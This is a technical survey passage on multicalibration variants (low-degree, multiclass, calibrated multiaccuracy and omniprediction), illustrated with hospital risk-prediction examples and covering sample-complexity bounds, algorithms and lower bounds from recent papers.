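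Each condition follows from the next one in the table, with some loss of accuracy. The power v^(k−1) changes at most k − 1 times as fast as v, so a smooth error of ε gives a degree-k error of at most (k − 1)ε. The step from full to smooth loses more. A smooth weight function is nearly constant on each interval, so its error is at most the sum of the errors on the 1/δ intervals, plus δ for rounding. With δ = 0.05 there are 20 intervals, and the error on each must be at most 0.0025 to bring this total down to 0.1.

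Low-degree and smooth multicalibration are also less sensitive to small changes in the predictions. Suppose half the patients never fall ill and the other half always do. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital lowers the score to 0.49 for the healthy half and raises it to 0.51 for the sick half, the scores become slightly more accurate, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.49. The degree-2 error rises only to about 0.005. In general, the degree-k error changes in proportion to the average change in the predictions, by a factor that grows linearly with k.

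### What degree 2 adds

Multiaccuracy makes the average prediction in a group match the average true probability p\*. Outcomes alone do not reveal the average of p\*², which an algorithm would need in order to match the averages of the squares as well. If no two patients have the same record, a hospital may be unable to tell whether every patient has a true probability of 1/2 or whether half have 0 and half have 1. The average of p\*² is 1/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

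The degree-2 test uses only recorded outcomes, and it requires E[g(X)p(X)(Y − p(X))] to be close to zero. When it is exactly zero, E[g p p\*] = E[g p²], and therefore

$$0\le\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(p^*-p)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[g\,p^{*2}\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g\,p\,p^*\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[g\,p^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[g\,p^{*2}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g\,p^2\big].$$

So E[g p²] ≤ E[g p\*²]. Since p and p\* also have the same average within the group, the variance of the predictions there is at most the variance of the true probabilities. If all members have the same true probability, they must all receive the same prediction.

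This rules out the overconfident predictor from the first section, which scored half of a group 1 and the other half 0 although everyone's true probability was 1/2. The average of p² was 1/2 and that of p\*² was 1/4, and the degree-2 test has the value −1/4. With a nonzero error ε, the variance of the predictions in a group of share μ can exceed that of the true probabilities by up to 4ε/μ. For a group with 20% of the patients, ε = 0.001 allows an excess of 0.02. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.2, which is of little use because the variance of values between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25.

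For higher degrees, a similar argument with Hölder's inequality gives E[g p^j] ≤ E[g p\*^j] for every j up to k. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that degree-2 multicalibration prevents predictions from being negatively correlated with the outcomes in any group, up to an error of order ε/μ. A multiaccurate predictor can have such a negative correlation, even when it comes from ordinary regression. In their example, a patient has two yes-or-no attributes and falls ill if exactly one is present. The groups are "attribute 1 present", "attribute 1 absent", and the same for attribute 2.

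| Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Share of patients | Outcome | Regression prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 1/3 | Well | 1/3 |
| Absent | Present | 1/3 | Ill | 2/3 |
| Present | Absent | 1/6 | Ill | 1/3 |
| Present | Present | 1/6 | Well | 2/3 |

The average prediction is right in all four groups. But among patients with attribute 1, those with the higher score stay well and those with the lower score fall ill. The degree-2 test on this group gives −1/27, or about −0.04, so it detects the problem.

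The same inequalities limit how well a predictor can appear to separate ill patients from healthy ones. Suppose half the patients have a 70% chance of illness and half have 30%, and a predictor gives them scores of 1 and 0. The average score is 0.7 among those who fall ill and 0.3 among the rest. Using the true probabilities as scores would give 0.58 and 0.42, so a hospital that compared predictors by these averages would prefer the overconfident one. Under degree-2 multicalibration, the average score among a group's ill members lies between the group's overall average score and the average true probability among its ill members, again up to a small error.

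Degree 2 also gives an accuracy guarantee. Suppose C contains the whole population and some graded risk scores c(X) with values between 0 and 1. If all the degree-2 errors are zero, then for every c in C

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p^*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p-p^*)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p)^2\big].$$

The equation holds because multiaccuracy makes the remaining error p\* − p uncorrelated with c, and the degree-2 test makes it uncorrelated with p. The predictor's mean squared distance from the true probabilities is therefore smaller than that of any score c in C by exactly the mean squared difference between p and c. If the multiaccuracy and degree-2 errors are each at most ε, the predictor's distance exceeds that of the best score in C by at most 4ε. The calculation uses the degree-2 test only on the population as a whole.

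Degree-2 multicalibration does not imply calibration, because errors at different scores can still cancel. Suppose a quarter of the patients have a score of 0.3 and a true rate of 0.4, half have a score of 0.5 and a rate of 0.4, and a quarter have a score of 0.7 and a rate of 0.8. Every score is off by 0.1, but both degree-2 tests on the population give exactly zero. The degree-3 test gives only 0.002, so a hospital would need a very small ε to detect the errors.

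### The algorithm and its sample size

Gopalan and colleagues use a correction loop with a weak agnostic learner. For a yes-or-no outcome it works as follows:

1. Give every patient the prediction 1/2.
2. For each weight function w, label every patient with w(p(X))(Y − p(X)) and call the learner.
3. If the learner returns a function c that correlates with the labels, add η·w(p(X))·c(X) to every prediction, where η is a small step size, clip the results to the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.
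4. Stop when the learner finds nothing for any weight function.

Suppose the learner returns a function with correlation at least ε/2 whenever some group has a correlation above ε. A step of size η = ε/2 then lowers the mean squared distance to the true probabilities by at least ε²/4. This distance starts at no more than 1/4, so the loop makes at most 1/ε² corrections, or 400 for ε = 0.05. The fixed-step loop for multiaccuracy has the same bound. A higher degree adds calls to the learner in each round but does not increase the bound on corrections.

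The loop does need more data than the one for multiaccuracy because, as with full multicalibration, its questions depend on earlier corrections. With a fresh sample for each correction and a learner that uses as few samples as possible, the total is of order

$$\frac{d+k\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

for a collection of VC dimension d. For a finite collection, log|C| replaces d. Searching under differential privacy reduces the exponent from 4 to 3, but the private search has to go through every combination of group and weight function.

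The paper compares this with reaching the same degree-k guarantee through full multicalibration. As in the conversion above, the error on each interval must be of order ε² for a fixed k, so a sample bound of 1/(error)⁴ becomes ε^−8. The ratio between the two bounds is above 200 at ε = 0.25 and 160,000 at ε = 0.05. These are upper bounds for one family of algorithms, and the paper does not prove that full multicalibration needs that much data.

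Later results narrow the gap considerably. If a group's biases over all scores sum to at most ε, then weighting the scores by values between 0 and 1 cannot produce an error above ε. Predictors with full multicalibration, which can be learned from about ε^−3 patients, therefore satisfy every degree-k condition with the same ε.

Low-degree multicalibration still needs fewer labelled patients than full multicalibration, by a factor of about 1/ε. Gopalan and colleagues suggested extending the forecasting game to low-degree weights, and a short calculation shows that this works. The auditor has only 2k|C| tests, one for each group, power and sign, and its coefficient c(v) is now a polynomial in the score v. With errors written as Y − v, the auditor's weighted average gain from a forecast of v is c(v)(Y − v). If c(0) is not positive, the forecaster can predict 0, and if c(1) is not negative, it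 can predict 1. Otherwise c is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and since a polynomial is continuous, the forecaster can choose a score in between where c is zero. The auditor's gain is never positive in any of these cases, and the bound no longer depends on the grid spacing or the number of sign patterns. About log(k|C|)/ε² patients are enough, the same rate as for multiaccuracy, although the resulting predictor is randomized. For 63 million groups, degree 2 and ε = 0.1, the constants from the earlier section give about 38,000 labelled patients, compared with 110,000 for full multicalibration with 20 scores.

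A small experiment in the 2022 paper supports the view that low-degree multicalibration overfits less than full multicalibration. The true probabilities are unknown in real data, so the researchers trained a neural network on census records and treated its predictions as the truth. They generated artificial records, drew outcomes from the first network's probabilities, and trained a second network on these records and outcomes. They then used boosting on a few thousand samples to correct the second network for multiaccuracy, degree-2 multicalibration or full multicalibration. All three methods reduced the multiaccuracy error on the training data. On new data, full multicalibration soon overfitted, and its multiaccuracy error rose quickly. Degree 2 kept that error low and, unlike multiaccuracy, also removed most of the excess variance in the predictions. The experiment covered one dataset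 with five random draws, and a better algorithm for full multicalibration would probably have made the comparison closer.

### Many possible outcomes

Suppose the hospital wants to predict which of ℓ conditions, such as pneumonia, sepsis or heart failure, will bring a patient back. A prediction is now a list of ℓ probabilities that add up to 1. Let Y_j equal 1 if condition j brings the patient back and 0 otherwise, and let p_j(X) be the predicted probability that it does.

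Full multicalibration requires accuracy among patients who receive the same list, and the number of possible lists grows very quickly with the number of conditions. To place every list within a total variation distance of 0.1 of a grid point, the grid used by Dwork and colleagues needs 11 lists for two conditions, 231 for three, 135,751 for five and about 1.7 trillion for ten. Checking all the lists at once adds little to the sample size, because the logarithm of their number is small. The sample must be large because errors add up, and if each of a trillion level sets may be off by a little, the total can be large. To guarantee a degree-k error of ε, the 2022 analysis reduces the permitted error per level set to about ε^(ℓ+1), and the number of patients then grows like 1/ε^(4(ℓ+1)).

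Low-degree multicalibration does not use the level sets. At degree 2, the tests for each group g are E[g(X)(Y_j − p_j(X))] and E[g(X)p_i(X)(Y_j − p_j(X))] for all conditions i and j. Ten conditions give 110 tests per group at degree 2 and 660 at degree 3. The number of tests grows like ℓ^k, which adds only k·log ℓ to the sample bound. The correction loop runs at most 8ℓ/ε² times, so the algorithm needs about ℓ(d + k·log ℓ)/ε⁴ patients. For three conditions, degree 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 30,000·d, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the 2022 bound through full multicalibration is about 3 × 10^28·d.

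The degree-2 tests are also useful when there are many conditions. Suppose the hospital draws one condition at random from each patient's predicted probabilities. If the predictions pass the tests, then within any group, the chance that the true condition is i and the drawn one is j is within ε/μ of the group's average of p_i p_j. The hospital can therefore estimate from the predictions alone how often it would confuse pneumonia with sepsis in that group.

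### How far later work reduced the dependence on ℓ

Two papers from 2023 improved these bounds by changing the update. The 2022 loop adds a correction to the list of probabilities and then moves the result back to a valid list. The number of corrections grows with ℓ because the bound on the loop's progress involves the squares of up to ℓ changes. Dwork and colleagues instead multiply each probability by a factor and rescale. The bound on progress then depends only on the largest change, and the number of corrections falls from order ℓ/ε² to order log ℓ/ε². For 1,000 conditions, the factor multiplying 1/ε² falls from 2ℓ = 2,000 to 2·ln ℓ ≈ 14. The better bound requires a uniform starting prediction. It can fail badly for a hospital that corrects an existing score, because a score that gives almost no probability to something that does happen is very far from the truth in the measure the proof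 uses.

Haghtalab and colleagues independently obtained the same reduction in the number of calls to a learning algorithm. The table shows how each cost depends on ℓ, without logarithmic factors in other quantities or polynomial factors in ℓ/ε in the second row:

| What must be at most ε | Cost | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each degree-k test | Labelled patients | ℓ | log ℓ |
| Total error over all level sets | Labelled patients | log\|C\| · (ℓ/ε)^(4ℓ) | log\|C\| + (1/ε)^ℓ |
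| Error of each level set separately | Calls to a learner | ℓ | log ℓ |

In the second row, the exponent falls from 4ℓ to ℓ, the base no longer contains ℓ, and the number of groups enters as a separate term. Dwork and colleagues achieve this by testing the total error directly, with one test for each set of possible combinations of group membership, condition and prediction. The logarithm of the number of tests is still about as large as the number of lists, so the number of patients required is still exponential in ℓ. Ignoring constants, the bound for ε = 0.1 is about 100 million patients for three conditions and about 10^20 for ten.

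The bounds of Haghtalab and colleagues are polynomial in ℓ because they limit the error of each level set separately. The number of patients needed still includes a term proportional to ℓ, because the logarithm of the number of level sets grows in proportion to ℓ. Their randomized predictor needs about (log|C| + ℓ)/ε² patients and their deterministic one about (log|C| + ℓ)/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee weakens as the number of conditions grows, because a predictor with ten conditions can easily spread its patients over thousands of level sets, each too small to exceed the error limit.

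### Which conditions allow polynomial time

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, studied the case without groups. A hospital has a predictor for ℓ conditions and wants to correct it without increasing its squared error. (It could always replace the predictor with the overall rates, which are calibrated but useless.)

The simplest condition, class-wise calibration, requires each condition's probability to be calibrated on its own. It is easy to achieve, but it can fail as soon as someone combines two conditions. In this example there are four equally common types of patient and four possible outcomes, two of which the table shows:

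| Type | Pneumonia: predicted, actual | Sepsis: predicted, actual | Either: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.6 |

Among patients with a pneumonia score of 0.2, the average rate of pneumonia is 0.2, and the same holds for the other scores. The other two outcomes are also calibrated, with suitable scores of 0.1 and 0.3. But a doctor who gives an antibiotic for either infection would add the scores for the two infections, and the sum would be off by 0.2 for every patient.

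A stronger condition, decision calibration, covers such combinations. For every set T of conditions and every threshold b, the average prediction must be right among the patients whose predicted probability for T is at least b. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that the number of samples needed is polynomial in ℓ, but Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum proved that the running time is unlikely to be polynomial. These patients form a halfspace in the space of predictions, and finding a violation is as hard as agnostically learning halfspaces. The proof relies on Daniely's result, and therefore on the assumption about random XOR constraints.

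Their alternative, projected smooth calibration, replaces the sharp threshold with a function that changes gradually. For every set T, the summed probabilities are then close to those of some perfectly calibrated predictor, which may differ for each T. Low-degree polynomials approximate gradual functions well, so an algorithm can search for violations using ℓ^O(1/ε) time and samples. This is polynomial in ℓ for each fixed ε, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to log(1/ε) raised to a power slightly below 1.

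| Condition | Cost |
|---|---|
| Class-wise calibration | Polynomial in ℓ |
| Low-degree calibration of degree k | Polynomial in ℓ and k |
| Projected smooth calibration | ℓ^O(1/ε) |
| Decision calibration | Polynomial samples, but as hard as learning halfspaces |
| All smooth functions of the whole list | Exponentially many samples |
| Accuracy at every list | Exponentially many samples |

The second row improves on the 2022 loop, which goes through about ℓ^k weight functions one by one. The 2024 paper avoids listing the monomials by using a kernel, a formula that computes a sum over all of them for two patients directly from the patients' predictions.

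The exponential lower bounds follow from comparing two hospitals. Both use exponentially many lists that are far apart, and each list is given to equally many patients. In the first hospital, each patient's condition is drawn at random from the predicted list, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the second, everyone with the same list has the same condition. Nobody can tell the hospitals apart before seeing two patients with the same list. As in the birthday problem, the number of patients this takes is about the square root of the number of lists, which is still exponential in ℓ. The bound applies to checking a given predictor, so a hospital may still be able to build a calibrated predictor from scratch with less data.

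The hard cases therefore involve errors spread over a huge number of rare lists. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, examined how much the measure has to discount such lists. They take the averaged error of each level set and condition, raise it to a power r, add up the results and take the r-th root. With r = 1 this is the total error, and as r grows it approaches the largest single error. For every r above 1, their algorithm corrects a given predictor in time polynomial in ℓ and 1/ε, using about

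$$\left(\frac{2^{1/(r-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\,r/(r-1)}}\right)^{2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, which include the only dependence on ℓ. The squared error of the predictor rises by at most a small amount.

The formula comes from ignoring rare level sets. If each ignored level set contains at most a share t of the patients, their errors raised to the power r add up to at most 2t^(r−1), which is small when t is small and r is above 1. For r = 2 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm can ignore every level set with less than 0.5% of the patients, and the formula gives 40,000 samples. It gives 16 million at r = 1.5 and about 10^28 at r = 1.1. If only the largest single error counts, it gives 100.

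The algorithm also avoids most of the extra samples needed when questions depend on earlier answers. It merges level sets but never splits them, so it can estimate the error of a merged set by adding the estimates for its parts. Bairaktari and Nguyen show that this increases the sample size only by logarithmic factors, whereas the private oracle of 2018 multiplied it by a power of 1/ε. The merging argument does not cover overlapping groups. For r above 1, the guarantee also places little constraint on a predictor that rarely gives two patients the same list.

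## Calibration plus multiaccuracy

Low-degree multicalibration still tests every group against some function of the score. Calibrated multiaccuracy drops this interaction. It requires the right average in every group, and calibration only on the population as a whole, so its error is the larger of two familiar quantities:

$$\mathrm{CMA}(p)=\max\{\mathrm{MA}(p),\ \mathrm{ECE}(p)\}.$$

This error was zero in the first section's example of two clinics, although the scores carried no information about patients at the north clinic. A hospital that has to defend its scores clinic by clinic therefore needs full multicalibration. The weaker condition is enough for several other purposes, and Lu and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it requires data from fewer patients.

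### Uses that do not need full multicalibration

The main use is omniprediction, where one predictor serves many loss functions. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) reached it by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. Let Ỹ be a simulated outcome, drawn with the predicted probability p(X), and let Δℓ(a) = ℓ(a,1) − ℓ(a,0) be the extra loss from action a if the patient falls ill. Since outcomes are 0 or 1, every rule a(X) for choosing actions satisfies

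$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(X),Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(X),\tilde Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\ell(a(X))\,(Y-p(X))\big].$$

The argument then takes three steps:

1. If p is multiaccurate on the test Δℓ(c(X)), a competing rule c has nearly the same expected loss on real and simulated outcomes.
2. On simulated outcomes the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so no rule beats the action k_ℓ(p(X)).
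3. The test Δℓ(k_ℓ(p(X))) depends only on the score, so calibration makes the real and simulated losses of this action nearly equal too.

For losses between 0 and 1, the predictor's loss therefore exceeds that of the best competing rule by at most MA(p) + ECE(p), where MA now uses the tests Δℓ(c(X)) as its groups.

Suppose again that a needless treatment has loss 1 and a missed one has loss 9. Then Δℓ is −1 for treating and 9 for not treating, so the competing rule "treat everyone over 70" gives a test equal to −1 for patients over 70 and 9 for the rest. This test is a weighted sum of the indicators of two groups, the over-70s and the whole population, so ordinary multiaccuracy on those two groups is enough to handle it.

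Calibrated multiaccuracy also replaces multicalibration in complexity theory. It has the full power of agnostic learning, as an earlier section described. Casacuberta and colleagues also used it to construct hardcore measures, which are weightings of the inputs under which no small program predicts a given function noticeably better than random guessing. Multiaccuracy yields measures with only half the best possible total weight, while a weighted form of calibrated multiaccuracy yields all of it. Dwork and Tankala used calibrated multiaccuracy to recover a theorem by Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan about when efficient tests can tell two sources of random samples apart.

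The 2022 paper's algorithm alternates between correcting a group, which requires a call to a weak learner, and recalibrating the scores, which does not. Both steps lower the mean squared distance to the true probabilities, so the worst-case number of calls is close to that for multiaccuracy alone. Recalibrating only once at the end is not enough because it can disturb the group averages. The paper also proves that, in general, no single weighted sum of the groups passed through an increasing function meets both conditions, and regression followed by isotonic regression produces a predictor of this form.

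### Three rates

Until 2026 the best sample bound for calibrated multiaccuracy with moderately many groups was ε^−3, the same as for multicalibration. Lu and colleagues found the rates up to logarithmic factors. The table also gives the resulting numbers for 63 million groups, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Requirement | Labelled patients | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
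| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | log\|C\|/ε² + ε^−5/2 | 9,000 | 280,000 | 50 million |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | log\|C\|/ε² + (log\|C\|)^(1/3) · ε^−8/3 | 15,000 | 740,000 | 280 million |
| Multicalibration, either kind | log\|C\|/ε² + ε^−3 | 15,000 | 1.2 million | 1 billion |

All three rates are of order ε^−3 when log|C| is about 1/ε, which for 63 million groups happens near ε = 0.05. For larger collections, the term log|C|/ε², which multiaccuracy alone requires, dominates all three.

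The randomized rate is the best possible over collections of any given size. For deterministic predictors, the matching lower bound holds only when log|C| is at least of order log(1/ε). With a constant number of graded tests, such as a frailty weight between 0 and 1, the deterministic rate lies between ε^(−5/2) and ε^(−8/3). With a constant number of ordinary groups, ε^(−2) patients are enough, as for multicalibration.

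### Rounding that preserves the mean

In the forecasting game for multicalibration, the grid of m scores adds an error of order 1/m and the sign patterns add √(m/n), which together give the rate ε^−3. Gibbs and Tibshirani had used this approach to get the same rate for calibrated multiaccuracy. The new randomized algorithm reduces the grid's error to order 1/m².

The algorithm first learns a score S that can take any value between 0 and 1, then rounds it to a grid. A score of 0.33 between the grid points 0.3 and 0.4 becomes 0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.33, so rounding does not change the average prediction in any group or increase the multiaccuracy error.

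It does affect calibration. The patients who move down to 0.3 make that score too low by 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021, and those who move up to 0.4 make that score too high by 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021. In general, a score s between neighbouring grid points a and b adds a bias of (s − a)(b − s)/(b − a) at each end, with opposite signs. Let q_j be the average of this quantity over all patients, counting only those with scores in the j-th interval. A grid point between two intervals receives a bias of q_j in one direction from the interval above it and q_{j−1} in the other direction from the interval below. With M intervals, the total calibration error from rounding is at most

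$$q_1+q_M+\sum_{i<M}\big|q_{i+1}-q_i\big|.$$

If all the q_j are equal, the sum vanishes and only the two ends of the grid contribute. Suppose the scores are spread evenly and the grid has ten intervals of width 0.1. Then each q_j is 1/600, so the total error is 1/300, or about 0.003. Without the cancellation it would be ten times as large.

Real scores bunch together, so the algorithm fits the grid to them. Starting at 0, it moves the right end of the interval upwards until q_j reaches 1/(64m²), then starts the next interval there. This makes the intervals narrow where scores are common. The number of intervals is still of order m. Because q_j is at most a quarter of the interval's width times its share of the patients, each interval that reaches the threshold has √(width × share) of at least 1/(4m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these square roots add up to at most 1, so at most 4m intervals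 reach the threshold.

This seems circular because the grid depends on the learned scores, and the scores must pass calibration tests that depend on the grid. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by preparing for every grid in advance. For each grid and each choice of plus or minus at its points, the test of an unrounded score is the average sign after rounding, which interpolates linearly between the signs. For example, with plus at 0.3 and minus at 0.4, the test equals 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at a score of 0.33. The learner plays the forecasting game against all the groups and all such tests whose grids have order m points from a fine mesh. The logarithm of the number of tests is only of order m, up to a logarithmic factor. Because the tests are continuous in the score, the forecaster can choose a score at which the auditor gains nothing, as in the calculation for low-degree weights.

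Up to logarithmic factors, the total error is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|C|+m}{n}}+\frac{1}{m^2}.$$

Setting √(m/n) equal to 1/m² gives m = n^(1/5) and an error of n^−2/5, so n is of order ε^−5/2. At ε = 0.01 the predictor needs about 10 distinct scores, while multicalibration needs about 100. This approach would not work for multicalibration, because the q_j would have to be nearly equal inside every group at once, and one grid cannot generally achieve that.

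The running time is polynomial in n and |C|. The weight of an interpolated test splits into one factor per interval, so the algorithm can sum over all the tests without listing them, though it still goes through the list of groups. To score a new patient, the algorithm picks one of the n stored rules at random, computes the score and rounds it at random.

### Why 5/2 is the limit

The lower bound holds even when the collection contains a single function x. For example, suppose a hospital sees k = 10 equally common types of patient, whose known baseline rates rise in equal steps from 0.30 to 0.75. The true rate of each type either equals its baseline or exceeds it by a hidden amount of order 1/k². The function x also rises in equal steps from type to type, so the baseline b is a constant plus a multiple of x.

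Calibration makes both E[Y − P] and E[P(Y − P)] small, where P is the score the patient receives, and multiaccuracy does the same for E[x(Y − P)]. Together, these imply that E[(P − b)(Y − P)] is small. Because Y is on average almost equal to b, this quantity is close to −E[(P − b)²], so the scores must lie within about √ε of the baselines. If the baselines are about √ε apart, which takes k of order 1/√ε types, the patient's type can be inferred from most scores. Calibration then requires the scores to reflect the hidden amounts, which are of order ε. Detecting each amount takes about 1/ε² patients of that type, so the total across all k types is of order ε^−5/2. Gibbs and Tibshirani used this example for deterministic predictors, and Lu and colleagues extended the argument to randomized ones.

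### The price of a fixed score

For multicalibration, a deterministic predictor needs no more patients than a randomized one. The grid spacing is about ε, so giving a common record the grid score nearest to its estimated rate adds little error. But for calibrated multiaccuracy at ε = 0.01, the randomized predictor's grid has only about ten points. If 5% of patients share a record with a score of 0.33, a deterministic predictor on that grid would have to give them all 0.3 or all 0.4, losing the random mixture of the two scores that kept the group averages right.

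A lower bound confirms this difficulty for deterministic predictors. It uses R ordered types with baseline rates about 1/R apart and hidden shifts of size ε up or down. A suitable collection of groups forces each type's average score to lie, on average over the types, within about ε√(R/log|C|) of its baseline. If this distance is smaller than the gap between baselines, a deterministic predictor must give most types their own score. Calibration then requires it to get each type's shift right, which takes about 1/ε² patients per type. The largest R for which this works is of order (log|C|)^(1/3) · ε^−2/3, which gives the rate in the table. A randomized predictor avoids the problem because neighbouring types can share scores in different proportions and still have different averages.

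The matching algorithm first learns a deterministic score, using the confidence intervals and fixed seeds of Noarov and Roth. It then leaves the most common records alone, sorts all other patients into K categories, and gives everyone in a category the category's average score. This averaging does not harm calibration, but it can change a group's average prediction if the group's members tend to have higher or lower scores than others in their category.

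To prevent this, the algorithm sorts patients by f(x) + λS(x), where f is a weighted average of the group functions and their negatives, and λ is a positive number. Within a category this sum is nearly constant, so f is low where the score is high. Averaging the scores therefore cannot raise the weighted average of the groups' errors by much. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are weights that fall only on the groups whose error rises most, so the weighted average rise equals the largest rise. The remaining error is of order √(log|C|/K³). Setting it equal to ε gives K = (log|C|/ε²)^(1/3), and learning with K categories takes about K/ε² patients.

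A direct implementation may need exponential time, because it searches over weightings and averages over all the ways of assigning patients to categories. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the same rate. A hospital that wants a fixed score in polynomial time can use Noarov and Roth's multicalibrated predictor, which has a rate of ε^−3. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found the construction with categories in a run of about 24 hours, when Lu and colleagues already had the other three bounds.

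### Omniprediction without full calibration

Omniprediction requires even less than calibrated multiaccuracy. Step 3 of the argument used calibration only for the test Δℓ(k_ℓ(p(X))). With treatment costs of 1 and 9, this test is 9 for scores up to 0.1 and −1 above. So the hospital needs the average outcome to be right on each side of the treatment threshold, but not at each score. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* shows that the same holds for every bounded loss. Checking one threshold at a time controls the error in step 3 to within a factor of 2.

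This requirement is much weaker than calibration. Suppose there are 100 distinct scores, each given to 1% of the patients, and the scores are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. The calibration error is 0.1, but the total bias below any threshold is at most 0.001. The scores are inaccurate as probabilities, but a doctor who only compares them with a threshold loses little.

It is also much cheaper to learn. Calibration on m scores involves 2^m sign patterns, whose logarithm grows with m, whereas there are only about m thresholds. The grid can then be very fine at the cost of a logarithm. The remaining cost comes from multiaccuracy on the tests derived from the losses, and the total is of order d/ε² patients, where d is the VC dimension of those tests or its analogue for graded functions. Finding the best rule for a single loss can already take that many. The tests depend on the family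 of losses:

| Losses | Tests for each competing function c |
|---|---|
| Squared, logistic and similar losses from generalized linear models | c(X) itself |
| Convex losses with bounded slope | max(0, c(X) − θ) for each θ |
| All losses of bounded variation, including every bounded convex loss | Whether c(X) is above θ, for each θ |

If the competitors are yes-or-no rules, the thresholds in the last row add essentially nothing, and d is the VC dimension of C. The guarantee is always relative to the competitors. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that competing with every possible function amounts to learning the true probabilities.

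The d/ε² predictor in the 2025 paper is randomized. The earlier deterministic method, which relied on full calibration, had a bound of about d/ε⁴ + ε^−10. Gibbs and Tibshirani then found a deterministic method at the optimal rate for proper losses, meaning those for which the true probability is always a best prediction. It fits a separate classifier for each threshold and combines them into one score. If one classifier puts a patient's risk above 0.5 and another puts it below 0.1, the method looks up the observed rate among all patients with that conflict. In their experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts, this method and the game-based one had similar errors, while boosting methods that aim for calibration did worse.

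Noarov and Roth removed the restriction to proper losses. Their interval method works for any finite list of tests of the record and the score, and needs about 1/ε² patients times the logarithm of the list's length. With the threshold tests and the loss-derived tests, it gives a deterministic omnipredictor from about d/ε² patients. Making the score deterministic takes no extra patients here because the method learns a deterministic score directly against these tests, without rounding it to a coarse grid.

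These algorithms list the tests or a finite cover of them. With only an ERM oracle, the 2025 paper's algorithm needs about d/ε⁴ patients, because its proof has to cover thresholds of weighted sums of about 1/ε² functions, and the dimension of that class can reach d/ε². The paper left open whether the extra factor of 1/ε² is necessary. It didn't take the more direct route because that required a learner like the one Buzaglo and Hazan have since found. Using their learner in the online version of the algorithm would probably reduce the number of patients to about d/ε².
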